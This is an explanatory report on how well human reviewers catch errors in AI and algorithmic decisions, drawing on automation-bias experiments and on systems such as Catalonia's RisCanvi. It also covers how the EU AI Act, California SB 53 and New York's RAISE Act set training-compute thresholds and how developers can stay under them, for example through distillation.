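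In the 14 cases where the AI raised a false alarm, however, the readers did better with it, correctly clearing 39% of the cases, up from 21% without it. A greater reluctance to call cases suspicious could explain both changes, since it would lead readers to miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* (2024), another mammography experiment, found a similar pattern. Sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, while the share of healthy cases that readers cleared rose from 67% to 86%. Automation bias may explain part of the fall in Taib and colleagues' study, but some of it could reflect a general shift in caution.

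People can also read the evidence correctly and still follow the AI when deciding what to do. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation from October 2026, radiology residents rated breast images and chose how to manage the patient. When the AI's estimate was wrong but the residents rated the image correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI 19.4% of the time. The reverse, a wrong rating with the right management, occurred in 4.3% of evaluations. An employer could therefore show that its recruiters assessed each CV accurately without showing that those assessments determined who got an interview.

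### Physicians with a language model

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested whether training keeps people from following wrong AI advice. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

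Physicians offered error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The flawed recommendations contained errors in only half of the cases, so if both groups did equally well on the others, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in those cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that consulting the model was optional and that about 70% of participants did so.

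The course clearly didn't fully protect these physicians from flawed advice, but it may have helped. The trial can't show whether it did, because it had no untrained group. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review from September 2026, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that did make this comparison. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but incorrect advice made them significantly less accurate than they were on their own.

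Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found the opposite problem: physicians failed to benefit from a model that outperformed them. In their trial, 50 physicians worked through difficult cases, half with access to GPT-4 and half with only the usual resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why access helped so little, but the physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or asked the model poor questions. A later trial with GPT-4 found a modest improvement, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026).

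### Recruiters who ignored the program and still absorbed its bias

The experiment closest to the hiring program comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose whom to hire or lend to in 12 pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

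One group of professionals chose without AI. A second group received grades from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality. A third group received grades from a "generic" program that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the program could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals paid little attention to either program. Even when the grades clearly favoured one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the grades. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore concluded that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

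Yet the generic program still changed who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women. With the fair program this preference disappeared, and with the generic one it became discrimination against women. The generic program also led to discrimination against Italians. A small push can have this effect because it always goes in the same direction. If a recruiter would pick the man in 48 of 100 mixed pairs, and a program shifts five more choices towards men, the recruiter picks 53 men. The recruiter could override the program often and still pass on its bias, so a high override rate is weak evidence that a program lacks material influence.

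The professionals were also no less likely to follow the biased program than the fair one, despite the warning. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override the program. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

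American participants seem to have followed biased advice more readily. In a University of Washington experiment, 528 people screened applicants for 16 kinds of job with simulated AI recommendations. Their choices mirrored the racial bias in the recommendations even when it was moderate, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

### When review beats the program alone

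Whether a reviewer improves on a program depends on how often the program is wrong, how many of its errors the reviewer corrects, and how often the reviewer spoils a correct output. Let *e* be the program's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *o* the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. The joint error rate is then

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*o*

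Suppose the hiring program processes 1,000 applications and gets 100 wrong, so *e* = 0.10. The recruiter wrongly overrides 3% of the 900 correct outputs, which adds 27 errors. To reduce total errors, the recruiter must correct more than 27 of the program's 100 errors, so *d* must exceed 0.27. With *d* = 0.20, 80 of the program's errors remain and the joint error rate is 10.7%, slightly worse than having no reviewer. With *d* = 0.60, the joint error rate is 6.7%.

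In general, review beats the program alone only if *d* is greater than (1 − *e*)*o*/*e*. This condition gets harder to meet as programs improve. If the program is wrong in only 1% of cases and the recruiter still overrides 3% of its correct outputs, even a recruiter who corrects every error makes the overall result worse. Review can still be worthwhile, because the formula counts all errors equally, and catching one catastrophic error may outweigh introducing many minor ones.

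The mammography results from Dratsch and colleagues can serve as rough values for *d* and *o*. The last column assumes that the radiologists would behave the same way with a more accurate program, which is uncertain.

| Radiologists | *d* | *o* | Joint error if the program is wrong in 30% of cases | Joint error if it is wrong in 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 0.198 | 0.203 | 38% | 26% |
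| Moderately experienced | 0.248 | 0.187 | 36% | 24% |
| Very experienced | 0.455 | 0.177 | 29% | 21% |

At the experiment's error rate of 30%, only the very experienced group improves on the program, and only slightly. At 10%, all three groups at least double the error rate, mostly by rejecting correct ratings. But people can catch far more errors than these groups did. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. They presumably caught the rest, which would put *d* at about 0.75 for that kind of error.

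The joint error rate can also be compared with the recruiter's error rate without the program. If the recruiter would make 15% errors alone, the joint rate of 10.7% at *d* = 0.20 is a clear improvement on the recruiter but slightly worse than the program. A vendor could then truthfully report that its program helps recruiters, even though the recruiters don't lower the program's error rate. If the recruiter would make only 5% errors alone, even the joint rate of 6.7% means that the program has made hiring worse.

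*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest summary of this research, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences in standard deviations so that results from different tests could be compared. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

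When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, in which the AI was right 73% of the time. People classifying photos of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was less than the AI scored by itself. By the formula, the people classifying birds must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, and those reading reviews must have overridden at least 5% of its correct answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

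These averages may understate what people can learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Combinations of people and AI tended to do better in those conditions, especially if the AI also explained its answers. Explanations without such feedback were associated with worse results. No experiment had varied the feedback, so the link may not be causal. Recruiters rarely learn how rejected applicants would have performed, so much of hiring resembles the experiments without feedback.

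The best evidence in favour of AI support comes from a Swedish mammography trial with about 106,000 women, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *The Lancet*). Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for standard reading by two radiologists without it. The rate of false alarms was the same, and the AI cut the reading workload by 44%. Because the trial involved real patients, it is stronger evidence on whether AI support helps overall than small experiments with planted errors.

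The Swedish trial does not settle whether radiologists catch the AI's errors, because it had no group that relied on AI alone. The AI sorted mammograms by risk, sent them to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious spots, as Lund University explains. If a program is right more often than people, it can improve their results even if they never correct it. The trial's good outcomes are a reason to use such a system, but they don't show that its human reviewers are an effective safeguard.

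### What wording changes

Experiments that vary only whether an AI's output is labeled advice or a decision seem to be very rare. Such an experiment could give two groups of recruiters the same scores from the same program, telling one group that the program advises them and the other that it decides unless they object. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The radiologists and physicians who followed wrong suggestions were also all free to ignore them. The research therefore provides ample evidence of how people perform when AI output is officially advice, but little on whether they would perform differently if it were officially a decision.

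Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) ran the closest experiment, reported in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*. They showed 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants had to send medical help, or call the police if they thought the man might turn violent. Some saw a recommendation from a model, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw the same output as the presence or absence of a flag for risk of violence. A biased version of the model suggested the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men.

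The table gives the odds of calling the police when the AI's output supported doing so, divided by the odds when it did not. A value of 1 means that the AI had no effect.

| Participants | Recommendation, unbiased model | Recommendation, biased model | Flag, unbiased model | Flag, biased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 2.82 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts | 2.87 | 3.82 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

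Recommendations strongly influenced both groups, while flags had much less influence. The instructions already linked violence to calling the police, so a flag carried nearly the same information as a recommendation. The wording therefore probably made the difference. Adam and colleagues also found that biased recommendations led participants to call the police more often for African-American and Muslim men, but biased flags did not. This second result is less certain. For African-American men, the clinicians' odds were 1.54 with recommendations and 1.12 with flags, and the margins of error overlap widely.

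This experiment supports advisory framing only when vendors change the output itself and not just the manual, because participants saw different words on the screen for every case. Renaming a list of the top five candidates "match insights" does not make that change. Flags also weakened good advice, since non-experts barely responded to them even when the model was unbiased. In the formula, softer wording may raise both *d*, the share of errors people correct, and *o*, the share of correct outputs they reject.

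Other experiments tested different labels. *Designing Human-AI Systems* (2024) found that the framing of an AI recommendation had no significant effect on hiring managers, possibly because they had other information about the candidates. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) gave participants advice on identifying aircraft and varied whether it supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst. Vodrahalli and colleagues made a similar comparison with over 1,100 crowdworkers. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. So labelling output as human or machine-made may not make experts much more careful.

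A human label can make other people trust advice more, though. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) describes a field experiment at a large European savings bank, where customers received investment advice either from an AI alone or from an AI and a banker who had the final say. Customers were more likely to follow the advice when a banker was involved, especially for riskier investments. The banker's involvement did not lower the quality of the advice, which was sound, so the extra trust did no harm. But if a recruiter merely confirms the hiring program's shortlist, a manager who believes that a colleague chose the names may check them less carefully than if they had come straight from the program.

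## What happens to human review in real workplaces?

Unlike experimenters, employers and public agencies rarely know which of a program's recommendations were wrong, so they usually report how often users override them. The override rate was around 5% or less for two public systems, in Catalonia and Poland, whose users were free to disagree with the program. American judges have often departed from the risk scores they receive, but it is unclear whether this improved their decisions.

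### Prison risk ratings in Catalonia

RisCanvi, which Catalan prisons introduced in 2009, estimates a prisoner's risk of five outcomes, including violent reoffending, self-harm and breaking the terms of their leave. Staff assess up to 43 risk factors, including drug abuse and a history of violence, and the program combines them into a low, medium or high rating for each outcome. The ratings inform decisions on temporary leave, transfers to a more open regime and parole.

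Officials present the ratings as guidance. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, Jordi Camps, head of the rehabilitation service, says that about 100 "validators" confirm the ratings and agree with the program in 95% of cases, "if not more". In *RisCanvi*, an El País article, Pascual (2021) reports Camps's estimate that staff change the rating in 1% of cases. Neither article gives the counts behind these figures.

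Alemán Aróstegui (2023), in *El uso del RisCanvi en la toma de decisiones penitenciarias*, describes 20 interviews with prison staff, officials, judges, prosecutors and lawyers between June and October 2022. The sample is not representative, but the interviews explain why a low override rate does not necessarily mean staff agree with the program. The professionals at the two prisons all said that the rating sometimes differs from their team's view of the prisoner. Several left it unchanged anyway, because they did not consider it important or saw no reason to change a result if they had entered the risk factors correctly.

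The manual does not specify when a correction is justified. One of the two validators interviewed regularly changes ratings, both up and down. The other rarely changes them and has only ever raised them.

Staff can also disagree with a rating in ways the override rate misses. Two professionals said people sometimes word the evidence to make a particular rating more likely. A team can also keep a high rating and still recommend leave if it attaches a plan for managing the risk. The records would then show no override, even though the rating had not determined the decision.

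### Job-seeker profiles in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. The program scored the answers to 24 questions, 16 of which a caseworker filled in during an interview. Caseworkers could change the resulting profile but did so in fewer than 4% of cases. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, reports that the rules made changes difficult. As in Catalonia, some staff entered answers to get the profile they wanted.

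It is hard to say what a correct profile would have been, because the ministry tuned the scoring to meet target shares without analysing what help the people in each profile needed. It first aimed to put about 60% of people in the middle profile and 20% in each of the others, then changed the targets to 70% and 15%. According to HIIG, the actual shares were 2% in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third, and people in the third had hardly any access to job programmes. A caseworker who accepted a profile was therefore approving a way of rationing help, and the low override rate can't be used to judge the program's accuracy.

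### American judges and child-welfare staff

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews evidence that judges in several American jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which inflated detention rates. Studies it cites, including those by Albright and by Stevenson and Doleac, found that judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Human review in these courts seems to have added its own bias. The judges may have known relevant facts that the score left out, but those facts would have to explain the racial difference.

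Staff who screened reports of child abuse and neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better: De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that they overrode many of the program's errors, according to Green. The screeners presumably heard the allegations directly from callers, and may have known things that the program's score didn't reflect. This finding is more useful than an override rate alone because it concerns cases in which the program was wrong.

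### What an override rate can show

A low override rate is equally consistent with an accurate program checked by attentive reviewers and a poor program whose reviewers accept almost everything. Suppose three offices each use a program to decide 1,000 yes-or-no cases.

| Office | Program's errors | Overrides | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate program, attentive staff | 50 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 10 |
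| Poor program, staff who override rarely and at random | 300 | 40 | 12 | 28 | 316 |
| Accurate program, staff who override often and at random | 50 | 200 | 10 | 190 | 230 |

The first two offices have the same override rate, 4%. The third office's staff increase the number of errors from 50 to 230, even though their override rate, which is five times as high, might make them look the most independent. Telling these offices apart requires counting overrides separately for cases the program got wrong and cases it got right.

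The override rate limits how many of a program's errors reviewers can have corrected, because each correction requires an override. If reviewers override a share *r* of the outputs and the program is wrong in a share *e* of them, they correct at most *r*/*e* of its errors.

RisCanvi's error rates are public. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit in the Catalan justice department's repository, used data on prisoners released in 2015 and followed until 2020. On the full 43-factor scale, 28% of those who later reoffended violently had been rated high risk for violent reoffending, as had 10% of those who did not. About 7% of the released prisoners in the data reoffended violently.

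At these rates, 68 of every 1,000 prisoners reoffend violently. The program rates 19 of them as high-risk and misses the other 49. It also gives a high rating to 93 people who do not reoffend violently. That makes 142 errors if a medium rating counts as a prediction that the person will not reoffend, as it does in the audit. By changing 1% of the ratings, staff could have corrected at most 10 errors, or 7% of the total, and by changing 5%, at most 35%.

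So the validators cannot have corrected most of the program's errors, whatever their reasons for agreeing with it. But that does not make them negligent, because nobody could have known about most of these errors until years later. In the El País article, the computer scientist Carlos Castillo says that people given the same 43 factors predict about as well as the program. He also reports that the program tends to be more lenient than human experts. More overrides might therefore have made the ratings harsher without making them more accurate.

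A fairer test would use errors that a reviewer could have noticed at the time. The validators told Alemán Aróstegui that some entries contradict each other and that colleagues sometimes copy old evidence without updating it. An auditor could find assessments with these faults and count how often someone corrected them before the rating took effect.

### How advice becomes a decision

Researchers who run experiments mostly attribute poor review to how individuals think and pay attention. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues from the Polish case that policy, organisation, professional standards and technology also shape what caseworkers can do. Most of the reasons Catalan staff gave for leaving ratings unchanged involved contextual factors like these.

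The most common complaint was a lack of time. Under RisCanvi's manual, the team is supposed to judge the risk factors together, but every professional except one said the validator does this alone. One validator admitted this was the wrong way to do it but said there was no time for anything else. Validators rarely meet the prisoners, so they have trouble spotting an entry that doesn't fit the person.

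Dribia Data Research's data include about 175,000 assessments from 2010 to 2021, excluding those made on release. With 100 validators, that is fewer than three a week each, so the number of cases may not be the main problem. But many validators also manage teams, and a full assessment requires evidence on 43 factors from a lawyer, a psychologist, an educator and a social worker. A manager could give validators more time for each case without changing the software, but would have to take it from other work.

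Disagreeing with the system also takes more effort than agreeing. Polish caseworkers had to give a reason only if they changed the profile. A psychologist in Catalonia said that a team has to provide many explanations if it supports leave for somebody with a high rating. Each requirement is sensible on its own, since a public body should be able to explain unusual decisions, but together with a lack of time, they make agreement the easiest way to finish a case. A performance target can have the same effect, as UnitedHealth's alleged 1% goal would for staff who review rehabilitation stays.

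Fear of blame makes this worse. A prison educator told Alemán Aróstegui that a high rating makes the team hesitate, because if the prisoner reoffends on leave, people will ask why the team ignored the warning. Another said staff are unwilling to take the risk at all for sexual offences. In the example above, 93 of the 112 people with high ratings do not reoffend violently. An official who refuses leave to one of those 93 will probably never find out that leave would have been safe, but many people will hear about a serious crime by a prisoner on leave.

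Some staff also feel unqualified to object. One psychologist said that professionals cannot explain or challenge a rating because they do not know how the program weighs the factors. An outside audit described by Euronews (2024) found that the calculations were "opaque" and that front-line staff were confused about how the final risk level is determined.

The ratings can gain authority as they move up the hierarchy. Judges usually receive them without a specific explanation, sometimes as just a row of five letters. One judge told Alemán Aróstegui that if a team recommends leave but doesn't correct a high rating, the rating must mean something, since the team could have changed it. But some staff don't correct ratings because they think little of them, and in those cases the judge is deferring to a judgement the team never made.

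### False reassurance and misplaced blame

Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict only "solely" automated decisions, while the others call for human discretion or for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all three approaches assume people can catch errors, which they mostly cannot do. The rules can then do harm by reassuring the public about flawed programs and allowing agencies to adopt them.

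One of Green's examples is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The court had concerns about the program's errors and biases, but allowed judges to use it in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. If judges are bad at spotting these errors, their discretion does not address the court's concerns.

RisCanvi's advisory status has had a similar effect on prisoners' rights. According to AlgorithmWatch, a prisoner would find it very hard to appeal against a rating, because judges consider that the prison administration makes the decision. The Spanish law professor Alejandro Huergo told AlgorithmWatch that Article 22 of the GDPR has "a big hole for these cases". The EU Court of Justice later narrowed this gap in the SCHUFA case.

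Elish argues that when human review of an automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame, even if the operator had little control. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" because it protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Green makes much the same point about government, where agency leaders choose the program but front-line staff are blamed for its mistakes.

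Some staff in the Catalan interviews believed that the prison administration had introduced RisCanvi partly to have a justification when something goes wrong. This suggests that a rating can also protect an official who follows it, so that blame falls mainly on those who depart from it. If staff understand this, the threat of blame will make them follow ratings more readily without making them more careful.

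The best field evidence against Green's pessimism comes from child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, who showed that people can catch a program's errors at work. Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of experiments and found that people improve on an AI when they are better at the task to begin with. Green acknowledges the Allegheny result but gives more weight to the many studies in which overrides made decisions worse. *El Estado algorítmico*, which discusses RisCanvi and the Spanish police tool VioGén, goes further and concludes that the AI Act's oversight duty is ineffective in practice. It relies on legal sources, technical assessments and official documents, which are weaker evidence about what reviewers do than interviews or case records would be.

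Green seems right that legislators should not assume review works, but wrong if the claim is that review cannot work. Green does not propose handing decisions over to programs. An agency would have to justify its program in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and could use the program only after public review and approval. These requirements would delay useful programs as well as bad ones. They would also have exposed the Polish system early, because the ministry would have had to explain why it set the size of each group in advance.

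### What better review would cost

The simplest measure is to give reviewers the authority to refuse an AI system's advice. The Catalan and Polish staff had this authority but rarely used it, while American judges used theirs often, with doubtful results. Reviewers clearly need this authority, and it is easy to grant on paper, but these cases suggest that it achieves little by itself.

Training does not always prevent automation bias. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the output, and a 20-hour course did not fully protect the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial. Some Catalan staff began using RisCanvi up to about two months before their training, and temporary replacements sometimes finished their contracts without any. Training these people first would be a modest expense, but they would also need time to apply what they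 learned.

Explanations can increase over-reliance, and in studies that Green cites they did not help people make better use of predictions. Berger and colleagues found that explanations were associated with better results only when people also got feedback. Prisons could provide some of this feedback by telling teams what happened to the people they assessed. Prisons would first have to collect data on these outcomes, which Dribia Data Research recommends so that auditors can regularly check the program's accuracy.

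Showing uncertainty would take less work, only one sentence per report. Instead of the word "high", a report to a judge could state that about one in six people with this rating later reoffended violently, the proportion in the example above. The effect on judges is unknown, and some might find "one in six" more alarming than "high".

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the advice keeps it from influencing their first judgement. They may still switch to a wrong answer afterwards, but the switch will be on record. This approach also takes longer. If a recruiter needs three minutes to read a CV, reading all 200 applications before seeing the scores takes 10 hours, while reading only the program's top 20 takes one. An employer that bought the program to avoid reading the other 180 would lose most of what it paid for.

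Fewer cases might give reviewers that time. Some Catalan professionals suggested assessing people with long sentences less often. But Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time, either because nobody had done one or because it had expired after six months. A longer validity period would make some of the expired assessments count as valid without anyone assessing the prisoners more often.

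Improving the program may do more good than improving the review. Dribia Data Research trained a newer model on RisCanvi's data and estimated that it could give 20% to 50% fewer high ratings to people who do not reoffend, while identifying as many of those who do. If that range held for violent reoffending, the new model would avoid 19 to 47 of the 93 mistaken high ratings in the example. Staff who change 1% of ratings could correct at most 10 of them. Green similarly advises agencies to fix or stop using any program they trust only because people will override it often.

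### When an advisory role reduces risk

European law has no settled test of good review. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) notes that nobody has yet fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful. Green reports that some European guidance treats very frequent agreement with a program as a sign that a decision is solely automated. Frequent agreement is a reasonable warning sign, but a company could easily satisfy a minimum override rate. For example, a recruiter could override the program on every shortlist by swapping the tenth and eleventh names, which would change hardly anything.

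An advisory role counts as a reduction in risk only if reviewers using the program make fewer or less serious mistakes than it would make alone. A recruiter using the hiring program would need information that the score does not contain, such as the full CV or an interview, and enough time to use it. Rejecting the program's advice should take no more effort than accepting it, and should bring the recruiter no more blame. The employer would also need results, collected under a normal workload from cases in which the score was wrong, showing that recruiters correct more errors than they add. It should check these results separately for each group of applicants, because the American judges' overrides fell more heavily on Black defendants.

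Nearly all of these conditions depend on the employer. The two Catalan validators had the same software, manual and formal powers, yet one regularly corrected ratings and the other almost never did. A vendor can make it easy to disagree with the program and test that design with recruiters. But the vendor classifies the program before any customer has reviewed its output, as with the AI Act's exemption for detecting decision-making patterns.

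## How do size thresholds for AI models work, and how are they avoided?

Some AI rules apply to models above a certain size, regardless of what the system is for or who has the final say. Legislators usually measure size by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. Describing the model differently doesn't change this number, but a developer can leave some operations out of the count or build on a model that another company has already trained.

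### Why legislators count operations

Regulators would prefer to measure dangerous abilities directly, but they can't test a model before it exists. A developer does know before training starts how much computing power, or compute, it plans to use. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, adds that outsiders can check this figure without seeing the model's design, and that large training runs cost so much that a compute threshold mainly affects well-funded companies. Capability has also tended to rise with compute. In data the study cites on 231 language models, those trained with more compute were generally better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word).

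For an ordinary language model, a developer can estimate the number of operations *C* from the number of parameters *P*, the adjustable values inside the model, and the number of training tokens *D*:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is below the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. The model would reach the threshold after nearly 24 trillion tokens. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, took about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, almost four times the threshold.

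A developer can also estimate the number of operations from hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. Meta used 16,384 chips, each capable of roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. At 40% of peak speed, they would need about 67 days for 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Erben and colleagues compared 23 estimates and found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average.

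### The lines in December 2026

The EU sets the lowest threshold. Above it, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and the provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, its AI Office still prefers to settle questions in talks with providers first.

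These rules cover only general-purpose models. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a second threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> training operations as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. But a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Classification depends on what the model can competently do, so a provider could not avoid the rules by calling a chatbot's model a transcription tool.

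*California SB 53* (2025) sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, so Llama 3.1 falls well below it. Developers above the threshold must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only those whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework.

The revenue test spares small companies, but revenue is a poor guide to who can build a dangerous model. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10<sup>25</sup> operations cost about $7 million, which suggests roughly $70 million for 10<sup>26</sup>. A start-up could raise that from investors without selling anything. The revenue figure was $100 million until legislators raised it to address opposition, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which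 developers the law covers. Instead, a state department must recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027.

New York narrowed its law in a similar way. The original RAISE Act applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on compute, regardless of their revenue, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It covered models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations that cost over $100 million to train. It also covered models made from them by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, if the compute cost more than $5 million. This clause addressed one of the main ways around a compute threshold. New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced these rules with California's definitions, which have no distillation clause. The governor signed the amendment in March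 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the original clause never took effect.

South Korea's draft rules of September 2025 also used a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. According to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, they covered models above that threshold and others the government designates as frontier or high-risk.

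| Law | Operations | Further test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10<sup>25</sup> | None, but the Commission can designate models below the line | In force, with fines since August |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10<sup>26</sup> | Same as California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
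| South Korea's AI law | 10<sup>26</sup> in the 2025 draft | Additional risk criteria | Law in force since January |

### What counts towards the EU total

The European Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, but its guidelines list what providers may leave out.

| Counts | Need not count |
|---|---|
| All training that adjusts the model's parameters | Tests of the finished model |
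| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Earlier training of any existing model whose parameters the provider builds on | Training a larger "parent" model used for distillation |
| | Training helper models, such as those that score answers |
| | Experiments that help only through what people learn from them |

A provider cannot restart the count of training compute by renaming an updated model, because the Commission treats everything the same provider develops from one large training run as a single model. The exclusions offer more ways to lower the count. Suppose a provider spends 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations training a trial model. If it continues training that model, those operations count. If it instead trains a new model on the trial model's outputs, it counts the operations used to generate the outputs,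 but not those used to train the trial model. If it also publishes the outputs, it doesn't have to count the operations used to generate them, but its competitors can then use the outputs too.

The estimate may also be off by 30%, as long as it reflects the provider's best judgement, so a provider that honestly reports 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> may have used about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Providers may also choose their method. If counting tokens gives 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> and counting chips gives 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, only the second figure triggers the duties. A provider that knew about the higher figure could hardly call the lower one its best judgement, but under the current guidelines the Commission might never learn of the higher figure. Erben and colleagues recommended requiring both estimates and using their geometric mean. In this example the mean is about 9.4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which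 is still below the threshold, but the Commission would see both estimates.

### How a capable model can stay below the line

Distillation is the clearest case. Suppose a developer trains the 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, two trillion of which were generated by Llama 3.1. Generating each token takes about two operations per Llama 3.1 parameter, or 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations for all two trillion. The developer adds this to the 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> used for training and reports 7.9 × 10<sup>24</sup>. If Llama 3.1's own training also counted, the total would be 4.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

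There are good reasons to leave out the parent model's training. Erben and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably measure how much of that training ends up in the quality of the parent's data. Counting all of it would also put every small model distilled from a frontier model above the threshold, however weak the small model was. But leaving it out means a distilled model can fall below the threshold even when it is nearly as capable as its parent.

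The gap may be smaller for a company that distils its own model. The European Commission mentions distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, so it could argue that the distilled version is legally the same model as its parent. The guidelines don't settle this, and the argument wouldn't work against a company that distils somebody else's model.

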